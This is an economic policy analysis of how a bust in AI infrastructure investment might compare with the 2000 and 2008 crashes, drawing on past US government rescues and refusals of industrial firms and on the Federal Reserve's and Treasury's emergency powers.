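In 2008 the losses reached lenders, several of which needed government rescues. American household wealth fell by $17 trillion, or 26 percent, from its 2007 peak. Nearly 9 million people lost their jobs and 10 million lost their homes. Many families had borrowed most of the price of their house, and many lenders had little capital and depended on loans they had to renew constantly. When house prices fell, families and lenders had to cut back at the same time.

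A crash could be closer to 2000 than to 2008, because the biggest AI investors have large profits and banks have much more capital than they did in 2008. Few households have borrowed to buy data centers. A $20 trillion loss would be larger in dollars than the 2008 loss, but only about 11 percent of today's household wealth. EconoTimes reported that the Fed compared the buildout with the telecom boom and noted that strong cash flow had limited the hyperscalers' need for debt until this year.

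Ramzanali fears something closer to the 2008 financial crisis, because borrowing has spread through special-purpose vehicles, private credit and other markets where few people can see who would bear the losses. The amounts are large enough to take that seriously. Subprime mortgages, the loans to risky borrowers that set off the crisis, totaled about $1.3 trillion in 2007, not much more than today's $1.1 trillion of public AI debt. But strong companies issued most of the AI debt, and long-term bonds don't have to be refinanced every night.

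A bust that began in December 2026 would probably resemble the one in 2000, but with heavier losses for private lenders and a larger effect on consumer spending. A later bust could be different if the borrowing continues. At this year's pace, public AI debt would more than double by the end of 2028, before repayments. Losses would be more likely to reach banks if much of the new money went to companies without other income and the funds lending it had borrowed heavily from banks.

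## Industrial companies that governments rescued or let fail

A company doesn't have to threaten the financial system to get a bailout. The US government guaranteed loans to the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 and to Chrysler in 1980, largely to save jobs. It refused to help the Penn Central railroad in 1970, and it let the telecom companies WorldCom and Global Crossing go bankrupt in 2002. A rescue was most likely when a company employed many people in one region and could not find private lenders to keep it running in bankruptcy. Most AI companies employ too few people to fit that pattern, and a working data center should be easier to keep open than a car factory.

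### Penn Central

Penn Central was the largest transportation company in the United States when it failed. Two rival railroads had merged to form it in 1968 but never managed to combine their operations. Trucks were taking its freight, and regulators let its rates rise more slowly than its costs. The railroad lost $102 million in the first quarter of 1970, according to *Guidelines For Rescuing Large Failing Firms And Municipalities* (1984), a study by GAO, Congress's auditor.

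In May 1970 Penn Central asked for emergency help. Officials discussed a $200 million loan guarantee from the Defense Department and another $750 million of guaranteed loans for the railroad industry. Opponents objected to rescuing a private company and its lenders with taxpayers' money, and to using funds meant for defense production. Both plans failed, and Penn Central filed for bankruptcy in June.

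The government did protect other companies from Penn Central's failure. The railroad had borrowed through commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies sell to investors, and its default scared buyers away from other companies' paper. The Federal Reserve supported the credit market rather than the railroad. ProPublica recounts that the Fed promised banks the reserves they needed to keep lending to their customers.

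Penn Central's trains kept running because the law didn't allow a bankrupt railroad to close. But the company lost more money by operating than it would have by shutting down. In March 1973 the bankruptcy court found that the railroad would probably have to stop running before October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Assistance to Troubled Industries*. Congress then created Conrail, which took over Penn Central and several other failed railroads in April 1976.

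Conrail cost the government about $7 billion. The government spent roughly $3 billion on the bankrupt railroads' property and most of the rest on operating losses, repairs and payments to workers. Conrail became profitable only after Congress loosened the regulation of freight rates and let it give up commuter trains. The government sold its 85 percent stake in 1987 and recovered about $2 billion in all. The government's net loss was about $5 billion, or $20 billion to $24 billion in 2019 prices.

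A $200 million guarantee in 1970 probably wouldn't have saved the railroad, so it might not have been cheaper than refusing. A loan doesn't help for long when a company's revenue doesn't cover its running costs. But the case shows that the public can end up paying even after the government refuses to help, if the service is too important to stop.

### Lockheed

Lockheed ran short of cash because it had underestimated the cost of a new airliner, the L-1011 TriStar, and had lost $484 million in contract disputes with the Defense Department. In February 1971 Rolls-Royce, which made the TriStar's engines, went into receivership. Lockheed's talks with its banks about $600 million in financing then broke down.

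Lockheed asked the government for help with what it called a liquidity problem. Supporters said bankruptcy would cost about 60,000 jobs, weaken national defense, and leave Boeing and McDonnell Douglas as the only American makers of large airliners. Nixon (1971) said in *Statement About Legislation To Provide Emergency Loan Guarantees for Major Business Enterprises* that the administration had wanted a bill for Lockheed alone but would accept one that covered any major company with temporary problems. The House approved the loan guarantees by 192 votes to 189 (Time, *The Lockheed Bailout Battle*), and the Senate by 49 to 48 (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 164*).

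The law provided up to $250 million in loan guarantees. In return, Lockheed had to pledge collateral and stop paying dividends. A board made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission could block asset sales and replace managers. With the guarantee in place, Lockheed's banks restructured $400 million of credit and its airline customers prepaid $100 million.

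Lockheed's guaranteed borrowing peaked at $245 million in 1974, and the guarantee ended in October 1977. The government made money partly because Lockheed never defaulted. *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (Staats 1978) reported a net gain to the Treasury of $30.5 million, mostly from fees. The fees averaged a little under 2 percent a year of the $250 million, probably much less than a private lender would have charged a company in Lockheed's position.

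The rescue preserved Lockheed as a defense contractor but did little for competition among airliner manufacturers. Lockheed sold 250 TriStars at a loss and left the market in the early 1980s. Some people GAO interviewed thought Lockheed and its creditors would have reached a deal without any guarantee.

### Chrysler in 1979

Chrysler was in deeper trouble than Lockheed. It had been slow to build small cars, it spread the cost of new safety and fuel rules over fewer vehicles than its competitors did, and its attempt to expand abroad had failed. Its share of the domestic market fell from 16 percent in 1967 to 8.6 percent in 1980. It lost $1.1 billion in 1979.

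Chrysler asked for federal help in the summer of 1979. It employed 134,000 people, many of them around Detroit, where unemployment was already high, and was the only maker of the Army's M-1 tank. Bickley (2008) sets out the debate in *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979*. Supporters cited a simulation in which Chrysler's collapse eliminated 500,000 jobs in the near term, including jobs at its suppliers. Opponents replied that Ford and General Motors would gain some of Chrysler's sales, that other companies could use the same capital, and that a buyer would keep the tank business running. Chrysler sold that business to General Dynamics in 1982, which supports the opponents' point about the tanks.

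Congress offered Chrysler up to $1.5 billion of loan guarantees, and the company used $1.2 billion. The terms were much stricter than Lockheed's. Chrysler had to find at least $1.43 billion of unguaranteed help from banks, workers, suppliers, dealers, state governments and others who would benefit. A federal board had to approve its operating plans, any asset sale above $5 million and large contracts. The government also received warrants, which gave it the right to buy 14.4 million Chrysler shares at $13 each.

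Chrysler repaid the loans in 1983, seven years early, and bought the warrants back for $311 million. For roughly three years of risk, taxpayers received about a quarter of the amount they had guaranteed, a far better return than they got from Lockheed.

Car buyers may have paid for part of Chrysler's rescue. In 1981, after pressure from the Reagan administration, Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States, which let American manufacturers charge more. Critics argue that Chrysler recovered only because of those limits. If so, the higher prices were part of the rescue's cost, though they don't appear in the government's accounts.

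### General Motors and Chrysler in 2008–09

General Motors (GM) and Chrysler had been losing customers for years when the financial crisis cut car sales and closed the credit markets. GM's US production fell 47 percent in 2009 and Chrysler's fell 57 percent. Ford faced the same slump, but it had arranged an $18 billion credit line in 2007 and didn't need a rescue.

The two companies asked for emergency loans late in 2008. The House approved them, but the Senate never voted on them. President George W. Bush instead used the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion fund Congress had created in October to rescue the financial system. Bush lent $24.8 billion to the carmakers and their finance companies, and the Obama administration raised the total to $79.7 billion.

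The Obama administration's terms included bankruptcy, though it first tried to get creditors, unions and dealers to agree to restructure out of court. When some refused, Chrysler filed for Chapter 11 in April 2009 and GM in June. Each left court after about a month, because the government had already arranged the new ownership and was paying for the case. Treasury lent GM about $30 billion during its bankruptcy. The New Bagehot Project's *Resolution and Restructuring*, part of a Yale archive of crisis responses, puts Treasury's bankruptcy loan to Chrysler at $1.89 billion. The government gave up repayment of much of its lending and received nearly 61 percent of the new GM and about 10 percent of the new Chrysler, while the old shareholders lost almost everything.

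The Congressional Research Service shows where the public gained and lost. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Peak aid | Recovered | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 50.2 | 39.7 | −10.5 |
| Chrysler | 10.9 | 9.6 | −1.3 |
| GMAC, GM's former finance company | 17.2 | 19.8 | +2.6 |
| Chrysler Financial | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 79.7 | 70.6 | −9.1 |

The Congressional Budget Office (2024) puts the cost at $12 billion because it accounts for the market risk the government took. Adjusted for inflation, both figures are smaller than the loss on Conrail.

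Critics think the government could have saved Chrysler and General Motors for less money. The Mercatus Center's *The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies* argues that ordinary bankruptcy might well have saved both companies, but adds that they might have needed "less intrusive" government help. That qualification matters because few if any private lenders could have provided $30 billion in the spring of 2009. A government guarantee of a private bankruptcy loan might have worked, though taxpayers would still have borne much of the risk.

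The 2009 bankruptcies also showed that customers would keep buying cars from a bankrupt automaker when the government backed the warranties. Most of the people GAO interviewed about Chrysler's situation in 1979 thought that bankruptcy would almost certainly have led to liquidation, because nobody would buy a car whose maker might not honor the warranty.

### The airlines in 2001 and 2020

The airlines were already losing money in a recession when the attacks of September 11, 2001, led the government to ground all civilian flights. Congress passed a $15 billion package within eleven days. It offered $5 billion in grants to cover losses from the attacks and $10 billion in loan guarantees.

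The government gave 407 airlines $4.6 billion in grants, with no provision for repayment. The guarantees were much harder to get, because a federal board judged each application separately. Sixteen airlines applied, and six received guarantees totaling about $1.6 billion, for which they paid fees and gave the government warrants. One of them, ATA, went bankrupt while still owing $125 million, but the government recovered most of that and made about $339 million on the guarantees overall. It also collected $1.8 billion in premiums for insuring airlines against war risks and paid only $10 million in claims. Counting the grants, taxpayers still lost about $2.5 billion.

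United Airlines was the most important applicant the board rejected. It requested a $1.8 billion guarantee, was refused in December 2002, and filed for Chapter 11 five days later. Banks financed the bankruptcy, which lasted three years, and United kept flying throughout. But the refusal also cost the federal pension insurer, which took over United's pension plans and with them more than $6 billion in benefits promised to workers.

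By April 2020, the pandemic had cut US airline passenger numbers by about 96 percent from a year earlier. The airlines asked for more than $50 billion in aid, and Congress gave the industry about $59 billion over the following year in three rounds of payroll support. Congress also offered loans, but the airlines barely used them.

In return for the payroll money, airlines could not lay off workers while the support lasted, and had to suspend dividends and share buybacks and limit executives' pay. About 70 percent of a large airline's payment was a grant, and the rest was mostly a low-interest loan. Treasury also took warrants, which it sold in 2024 for about $557 million, or less than 1 percent of what it had paid out.

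The conditions protected jobs only while the money lasted. When the first round ran out in October 2020, American and United furloughed about 32,000 people, then recalled them after Congress approved the second round. Taxpayers' money kept the industry able to fly again when passengers returned, but it also protected shareholders, who would have lost most of their investment under the terms GM accepted.

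### WorldCom and Global Crossing

WorldCom and Global Crossing borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to build and buy fiber-optic networks, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Competitors did the same, prices collapsed, and neither company could pay its debts. WorldCom had also hidden its losses with one of the largest accounting frauds in American history.

Neither company campaigned for federal loans as Lockheed had, so "refusal" fits only loosely. The government offered no bailout, and both companies used Chapter 11.

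| | WorldCom | Global Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Filed for bankruptcy | July 2002 | January 2002 |
| Debts | About $41 billion | About $12.4 billion |
| Left bankruptcy | April 2004, as MCI | December 2003 |
| What creditors recovered | About 36 cents on the dollar for most bondholders | Roughly 5 cents on the dollar overall |
| What buyers paid | Verizon bought the company in 2006 for about $8.5 billion | A Singapore company paid $250 million for 61.5 percent |
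| Did service continue? | Yes | Yes |

Global Crossing's creditors were due to receive an estimated $657 million, made up of $300 million in cash, $200 million in new notes, and 38.5 percent of the shares, worth about $157 million at the Singapore company's purchase price. Global Crossing had listed assets of $22.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy.

WorldCom's network earned enough to cover its operating costs once the company stopped paying interest on its debt. Private lenders agreed to finance the bankruptcy, federal agencies kept using the network, and the company emerged from bankruptcy with about $6 billion in cash. The change of ownership had little effect on customers, but thousands of employees lost their jobs.

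Defense concerns influenced who could buy Global Crossing's network in bankruptcy, but not whether taxpayers would save it. Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong company, had planned to invest alongside the Singapore buyer but withdrew during a US national security review. A similar review could exclude some of the richest foreign bidders for an AI company.

Many smaller companies did not recover. Ramzanali reports that 4,800 of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies founded in the boom no longer existed by mid-2003.

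### The equipment makers

Telecom suppliers that had lent heavily to their customers lost money when sales fell and again when the customers defaulted. By late 2000, the telephone equipment maker Lucent had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees. Several of those customers failed, and Lucent lost about $28 billion over the next two fiscal years. It survived by selling businesses and laying off most of its workers, and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006.

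The networking equipment maker Cisco also lent to some customers, but it had about $18 billion in cash and investments when sales fell in 2001. It wrote off $2.2 billion of parts and products it couldn't sell, returned to profit within a year and never came close to default. But its shares lost more than 80 percent of their value and didn't regain their peak until December 2025.

Nvidia resembles both Lucent and Cisco. Lucent's promises to customers equaled about 24 percent of its yearly revenue, and Nvidia's guarantees equal almost the same share of its revenue today. But Lucent's operations brought in almost no cash in 2000, while Nvidia could pay all its guarantees from four or five months of operating profit. Cisco's write-off is the better warning for Nvidia, because Nvidia orders parts from its suppliers so far ahead.

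### What separated rescue from refusal

| Case | Jobs | Defense role | Would private lenders fund it in bankruptcy? | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Central, 1970 | Many, across the Northeast | Some | Not for long | Recession | Refused, then taken over |
| Lockheed, 1971 | About 60,000 at risk, many in California | Strong | Doubtful | Just after a recession | Guarantee |
| Chrysler, 1979 | 134,000, many near Detroit | Sole maker of a tank | Unlikely | Start of a recession | Guarantee |
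| Airlines, 2001 | Nationwide | Some | For some airlines | After an attack | Grants and guarantees |
| United, 2002 | Nationwide | Some | Yes | Weak recovery | Refused |
| WorldCom, 2002 | About 60,000, scattered | Federal networks | Yes | Weak recovery | No aid |
| GM and Chrysler, 2008 | About 340,000 worldwide, many in the Midwest | Little | No | Financial crisis | Loans and managed bankruptcy |
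| Airlines, 2020 | Nationwide | Some | Not for all at once | Pandemic | Mostly grants |

Whether a company could borrow privately to keep operating in bankruptcy best distinguishes the companies that governments let fail from those they rescued. United and WorldCom could, so flights and phone calls continued after the government refused to help. GM could not, and the government funded its bankruptcy. Penn Central is an apparent exception because it got no help at first despite its weak finances. However, the law kept its trains running for a while, and Congress acted once they were about to stop.

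Having jobs concentrated in one area also helped companies get rescued. A plant closing in Detroit or Southern California gives a few members of Congress a strong reason to fight for a bill, while losing 60,000 jobs scattered across the country does not. Defense work helped Lockheed and Chrysler argue for aid, but it is a poor predictor of rescue. WorldCom supplied federal agencies and got no aid, while GM did little defense work and received more aid than any other industrial company.

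Governments were more likely to aid a company during a wider crisis, because private lenders had withdrawn and officials feared adding one more failure. The case for saving Chrysler was not obviously better in December 2008 than in 2006, but in 2006 an ordinary buyer or lender might have bought the company or lent it money.

Eight cases are too few for a precise forecast, and chance affected several of them. If one supporter in the Senate had voted the other way, Lockheed would have lost 49 to 48. GM might have run out of money before Obama took office if Congress had not created TARP for a different purpose two months before GM's rescue.

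GAO also notes that when one company's trouble reflects a problem across its industry, aid to the whole industry may be cheaper and more effective than rescuing companies one at a time. An AI bust would almost certainly affect the whole industry, so the 2001 and 2020 airline programs may be better models for a rescue than Lockheed's guarantee. However, in 2020 people expected passengers to come back eventually, while demand for surplus computing power would be less certain.

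### How AI companies compare

| Group | Jobs | Government's need for it | Could it operate in bankruptcy? | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | Very many, mostly outside AI | High for cloud services | Yes | Ford in 2008 |
| Nvidia | About 40,000, with most chips made in Asia | High for new chips | Yes | Cisco |
| Oracle | About 160,000 worldwide | High for databases | Yes | WorldCom |
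| CoreWeave and developers | Few permanent jobs | Modest | Working sites could, but unfinished ones might not | Global Crossing |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Thousands | Growing, but with substitutes | Probably, if they stopped developing new models | None |

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are like Ford, which had arranged its financing before the 2008 financial crisis. They employ enough people to attract political help but are unlikely to need it.

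Of the weaker companies, Oracle has the strongest case for a government rescue. It has more employees than Chrysler had in 1979, and many government agencies depend on its databases. But lenders would probably finance its older software business in bankruptcy, as they did WorldCom's network, so Oracle could keep the databases running under court supervision while it rejected leases on empty data centers. The case for a rescue would be stronger if credit markets had closed to all borrowers, as in 2008.

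CoreWeave and the data center developers look most like Global Crossing. They borrowed to build capacity ahead of demand, and their working sites could have new owners within months. Local officials might fight to save a half-built campus, but most of the jobs there are in construction and would end when it opened anyway.

Model developers are harder to classify. GAO called government aid a workout when it preserved an existing product, such as Chrysler's cars, and venture capital when it promoted a new one, such as synthetic fuels. Keeping ChatGPT available to its current users for six months would be a workout. Lending OpenAI enough to honor its computing contracts would be much closer to venture capital, because the money would mostly pay for models that don't exist yet and capacity that nobody has needed so far. No government in these cases rescued an individual company mainly to finance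 that kind of growth.

Jason Furman, an economist who helped design the Obama administration's response to the 2008 crisis, is confident that OpenAI would not merit a rescue. He advises OpenAI part-time on labor issues. In an interview described in *OpenAI's Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble* (Harikrishnan A, 2025), he said AI companies are "not banks" and "not too big to fail". He thought the failure of a large AI company might slow data center construction and contribute to a mild recession, which policymakers could handle with their usual tools.

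Furman's argument is a good reason not to rescue OpenAI, but a weaker reason to expect that the government won't. The government helped Lockheed, Chrysler and the airlines, which weren't banks either, because their failure would have hurt particular workers, places and government programs. An AI company would have to make a similar case.

### Fewer jobs, and chips that age

The comparison with earlier rescues is weakest on employment. Chrysler's guaranteed loans in 1979 came to about $9,000 per worker, or perhaps $36,000 in today's money. The loans to GM and Chrysler in 2008–09 came to about $180,000 per worker. CoreWeave had 881 employees at the end of 2024. Even if it has 5,000 now, a loan to cover the $7.5 billion it had to repay within a year of June 2026 would come to $1.5 million per worker.

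Counting suppliers' jobs would narrow the gap, but not by much. Chrysler bought parts from factories across the Midwest that could have failed with it, whereas much of a data center's equipment comes from abroad. American construction workers would lose work if building stopped, but rescuing a company that rents out finished data centers would not keep them employed. To do that, the government would have to pay for more data centers during a glut.

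A fall in retirement savings might put more pressure on Congress than lost jobs, because far more voters own AI shares than work for AI companies. But rescuing one company does little for savers if existing shareholders lose almost everything, as they did at GM. A rescue generous enough to protect shareholders would look more like the airline grants of 2020.

The other major difference is that AI companies' assets lose value faster. Earlier governments could wait. Conrail's tracks were still useful when investors bought the railroad in 1987, 17 years after Penn Central failed. Global Crossing's fiber was still useful when Level 3 bought the company for about $3 billion in 2011, eight years after it left bankruptcy.

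If AI chips lose their value evenly over five years, they would lose most or all of it in the time these rescues took. New chips backing a government-guaranteed loan would lose 60 percent of their value in the three years that Chrysler needed. They would keep only 10 percent after about four and a half years, which is how long the Treasury held GM shares after the bankruptcy. They would be worth nothing after the almost six years that Penn Central's assets took to reach Conrail.

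Even an ordinary bankruptcy would be expensive. WorldCom spent 21 months in court, long enough for chips with a five-year life to lose about a third of their value. Chips that customers kept renting could earn money during that time, but chips in an unfinished building would earn nothing. Lenders and courts would therefore have to settle who owns the chips much faster than they did with telecom networks. GM's one-month bankruptcy shows that a quick settlement is possible when someone with enough money arranges the deal in advance. In an AI bust, a hyperscaler could do this if it wanted the capacity.

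A data center's buildings and power connections are most like railroad tracks and fiber, because a new owner could keep them and install newer chips. If a government had to take over a failed data center, as it did the railroads, the site and its electricity supply would probably be worth more than the computers inside.

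## What US authorities could do

The US government can quickly support credit markets and banks, but current law gives it few ways to save a single AI company. The Federal Reserve can lend to broad groups of borrowers if the Treasury approves, and the president can redirect some money that Congress has already provided. Neither power could easily provide the billions that CoreWeave or OpenAI would need in a crash, so rescuing either company would almost certainly require a new law.

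### The rescue of AIG

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed lend to borrowers other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Congress added it in 1932. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* counts 123 loans to nonfinancial companies over the next four years, totaling only $1.5 million. The Fed made no more loans to nonbanks under this power until 2008. In 2008, it could lend to any company that couldn't borrow enough elsewhere, if five members of the Fed's board agreed and the regional Reserve Bank making the loan was satisfied with the collateral.

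American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, received the most help. It had lost heavily on derivatives and on a program that lent out its insurance subsidiaries' securities. Rating agencies downgraded it in September 2008, and its trading partners immediately demanded about $14–15 billion in collateral. On September 16 the Fed agreed to lend it up to $85 billion at a high interest rate, and the government took nearly 80 percent of its shares.

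The Fed's first loan to AIG was too small, so it lent more and financed vehicles that bought AIG's troubled securities. The Treasury added money from TARP, the financial rescue fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* puts peak commitments at $182.3 billion and the money paid out at $141.8 billion. The Fed's part of the rescue earned $35.6 billion and TARP's part lost $12.5 billion, a net gain of about $23.1 billion. That is the cash gain, with no adjustment for the risk the government took, so the true return was lower.

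Much of the AIG rescue money went straight to banks and other trading partners, which might not have been paid in full if AIG had gone bankrupt. A loan that let OpenAI honor its computing contracts would likewise mainly benefit Oracle and other suppliers.

### Why Lehman got no loan

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy one day before the Fed agreed to save AIG. Fed officials say the law prevented them from saving Lehman too. Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's general counsel, testified in *Too Big to Fail* that AIG could pledge sound insurance businesses as collateral, while Lehman needed a "naked" guarantee, unsecured and unlimited, that the Fed had no power to give. Bernanke (2010), who chaired the Fed during the crisis, likewise told Congress in *Lessons from the Failure of Lehman Brothers* that Lehman needed new capital as well as an open-ended guarantee.

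*The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (Ball, 2016) disputes this. At realistic values, Lehman had about $570 billion each in assets and liabilities, but $115 billion of the liabilities weren't due for at least a year. Even if every other creditor had demanded cash at once, Lehman would have needed to borrow $455 billion, with $570 billion of assets to pledge. Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, estimates that about $88 billion would in practice have kept it open for weeks or months. He found no evidence that officials had examined Lehman's collateral before letting it fail, and concludes that politics and officials' underestimate of the damage explain the decision better.

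Ball's calculation depends on what Lehman's assets were worth in a panic. If they had been worth 20 percent less, the spare collateral in the worst case would have disappeared. But Ball's evidence about what officials discussed is hard to reconcile with their later account. Nobody had defined satisfactory collateral, so officials had wide discretion over which companies to save. In 2010, Congress set out to reduce that discretion.

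### The limits added in 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, rewrote Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which covers emergency lending. The Fed can now lend under that section only through a program with "broad-based eligibility" that provides liquidity to the financial system. The statute excludes any program meant to help a "single and specific company" avoid bankruptcy. The Treasury secretary must approve each program in advance.

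Critics worried that the Fed could get around the ban by putting two or three failing companies into one program. The Federal Reserve (2015) responded with a rule that requires at least five eligible borrowers and prohibits programs designed to save specific companies from bankruptcy, no matter how many. A program for the five largest neoclouds would have enough eligible borrowers but would still be illegal if its purpose were to save them from bankruptcy.

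A program that lent to any investor holding highly rated data center bonds would have a better chance, because it would support an identifiable market. The Fed has done something similar for consumer and business credit through its Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility, which lent to investors who bought securities backed by car, student and equipment loans. But offering credit doesn't guarantee that investors will want more of the assets. Treasury had envisioned a $1 trillion program in the financial crisis, but lending peaked at $48 billion.

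The statute bars the Fed from lending to insolvent borrowers, but counts a company as insolvent only if it is in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. The Fed's 2015 rule adds companies that have generally failed to pay undisputed debts on time over the previous 90 days. It also lets the Fed judge solvency from a company's accounts. Without that power, a company that owed more than its assets were worth could still qualify if it was paying its bills.

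The rule also bars loans to a healthy company that plans to pass the money to an insolvent one. For example, the Fed couldn't lend to Nvidia so that Nvidia could support an insolvent neocloud. This restriction matters more for AI than for most industries because of AI's circular financing.

The Fed must charge borrowers a penalty rate, which is higher than the market rate in normal times but can be lower than the market rate in a crisis. Suppose a company normally borrows at 5.5 percent and investors now demand 8.5 percent. A $10 billion Fed loan at 7 percent would satisfy the rule and save the company $150 million a year.

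Collateral would be a harder problem for neoclouds. The Fed must assign a value to whatever a borrower pledges, and used chips could be worth little in a bust. CoreWeave has also already pledged many of its chips to other lenders. As collateral, Oracle's older software business looks more like the insurance companies that AIG pledged, but the Fed can no longer lend to a single company the way it lent to AIG.

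These limits might not hold in a crisis. In 2008 the law allowed loans but not purchases, so the Fed lent to vehicles it controlled and had them buy assets. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the restrictions were weaker than they had appeared. Jeb Hensarling, a former chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, argued that the 2010 reform had failed to rein in the Fed. But the ban on saving a named company is much more explicit than the earlier rules, and the Treasury secretary now shares responsibility for any attempt to stretch it.

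### The corporate bond programs of 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic nearly closed the corporate bond market. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields widened by about 2.5 percentage points for investment-grade companies and 5.5 points for junk-rated ones. *The Primary and Secondary Corporate Credit Facilities* (Boyarchenko, Cox and colleagues, 2022), a study by New York Fed staff, found that sales of new junk bonds almost stopped from March 4 to April 16. On March 23 the Fed announced two programs to buy corporate debt, one for new bonds and loans and the other for bonds that investors already held.

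The programs met the 2010 limits because they were open to a whole class of companies. They worked as follows:

1. The Treasury invested in an SPV, so that taxpayers' money there would absorb the first losses.
2. The New York Fed lent the SPV the rest of the money, secured by everything the SPV owned.
3. The SPV could buy a company's entire new bond issue, or up to 25 percent of an issue or loan that it shared with private investors.
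4. It could also buy existing bonds and exchange-traded funds that held them.

The Treasury pledged $75 billion to the two programs, which had a combined limit of $750 billion. For each dollar of Treasury money, the Federal Reserve could buy $10 of new debt from investment-grade issuers or $7 of other eligible new debt. Buying $100 billion of new debt on those terms would require $10 billion from the Treasury if the issuers were investment grade, or about $14 billion if they were not.

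The programs mostly worked by reassuring investors. Boyarchenko and colleagues found that the announcement sharply improved trading and restarted bond sales. The Fed bought only $14 billion of existing debt, and no company used the program for new bonds. The New York Fed's *Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility* records that the Treasury got back its full investment in 2021.

In 2020, the Federal Reserve would buy a company's existing bonds only if the company had been rated at least BBB− on March 22, the day before the program was announced. Under the same rule, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia would qualify easily, though they are also the least likely to need help. Oracle, rated BBB−, would only just qualify. The Fed later accepted some companies that were downgraded to junk after the cutoff, including Ford, so Oracle might still qualify if it were downgraded soon after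 an announcement, but a downgrade shortly before one could exclude it.

CoreWeave's corporate rating is junk, so it would not qualify for such a program, and neither would many data center projects. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, puts junk-rated debt at $37 billion of the roughly $80 billion of data center bonds sold in 2026. Some of CoreWeave's special-purpose vehicles have investment-grade loans, but the 2020 rules required an issuer to have most of its employees in the United States, and a vehicle that only owns chips may have no employees. OpenAI and Anthropic have little ordinary debt for the program to buy.

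Limits on each borrower would also restrict how much the Fed could help. regreport.info's *Fed releases new term sheet for Primary Market Corporate Credit Facility* (2020) describes a cap on a company's total debt of 130 percent of its highest level in the year before the crisis. CoreWeave's debt grew by a third in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would reach the cap in less than three months. The two programs together could also buy no more than $11.25 billion of any one company's debt, which is 1.5 percent of their combined limit. That is less than half of Oracle's estimated $24 billion shortfall in a year without new loans.

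Junk-rated companies might still benefit indirectly. In 2020, the Fed bought some funds that held junk bonds, and private investors started buying newly issued junk bonds again within a month of the Fed's first announcement of bond purchases. A similar program could help neoclouds sell bonds again without the Fed lending them anything.

The Fed would struggle to justify a new corporate bond program now, because investment-grade companies could still borrow at low spreads in late November 2026, unlike in March 2020. Congress also barred the Fed from reopening its 2020 corporate bond programs in a law passed at the end of that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19*. The Fed could probably design a program different enough from the old ones to be allowed, but the Treasury would have to find money that it could legally use for it.

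### Winding down a financial company

Dodd-Frank also created a way to close a large financial company without an ordinary bankruptcy. Under its Orderly Liquidation Authority, the Treasury secretary can put the company under the control of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which normally insures bank deposits and closes failed banks. According to the U.S. Treasury (2018), the secretary must consult the president and needs a supermajority vote from the Fed's board and, in most cases, from the FDIC's board as well. The secretary must also find that the company's default would seriously harm US financial stability.

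The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep essential operations going while it sells the business. Shareholders lose their money before creditors do, and the managers responsible for the failure lose their jobs. The law requires the FDIC to recover its costs from the company's assets or, if those fall short, from other large financial companies. The government has never used this procedure. American Banker reported that Bernanke thought it would have suited AIG, Lehman and the investment bank Bear Stearns.

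The Dodd-Frank Act's orderly liquidation authority would not cover a cloud company or a model developer. The U.S. Code excludes any company that gets less than 85 percent of its revenue from financial activities. Oracle, CoreWeave and OpenAI earn their revenue from software and computing, so they are far below that threshold. Officials couldn't avoid the test by declaring one of them systemically important, because the power to do that also covers only financial companies.

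An SPV that only owns and leases chips might count as a financial company, since regulators treat some equipment leasing as lending. But officials would also have to show that its failure threatened the whole financial system, and no single SPV of this kind seems large enough.

A large private credit firm or an insurer's parent company could pass the revenue test, so the procedure is available for some of the lenders behind the AI buildout. State authorities would normally handle the insurance company itself, and the FDIC would close a failed bank under separate rules. The procedure would protect the financial system from a sudden collapse, but it wouldn't rescue the company's owners.

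### Saving lenders while borrowers fail

The government could let neoclouds go bankrupt and spend its money on keeping banks open. It has two recent models.

In 2008 and early 2009 the Treasury used TARP to buy nearly $205 billion of preferred shares in US banks. The shares paid a fixed dividend and gave the government little say in running the banks. The Treasury also received warrants, and it eventually got back more than it invested. The new capital let banks absorb losses on bad loans without having to cut their lending as much.

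A program of that size would replace most of the $240 billion that banks might lose in a severe AI bust. Banks could then write off the loans and take over the collateral, and the AI companies' shareholders would get nothing. But TARP's authority to make new investments ended in 2010, so Congress would have to authorize another program.

The government can protect bank deposits without a new law. Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers included many technology startups, failed on March 10, 2023, after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. Most of its deposits were above the FDIC's $250,000 insurance limit. Two days later, officials promised to protect every depositor there and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. They used a systemic risk exception, which requires approval from the Treasury secretary and two-thirds of both the Fed's and the FDIC's boards. The promise did not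 cover shareholders. The FDIC first estimated the cost of covering uninsured deposits at about $16 billion and charged it to other banks.

The same exception could let AI companies that keep cash in a failing bank still meet payroll. It wouldn't repay a bank's bad loans or protect investors in a private credit fund.

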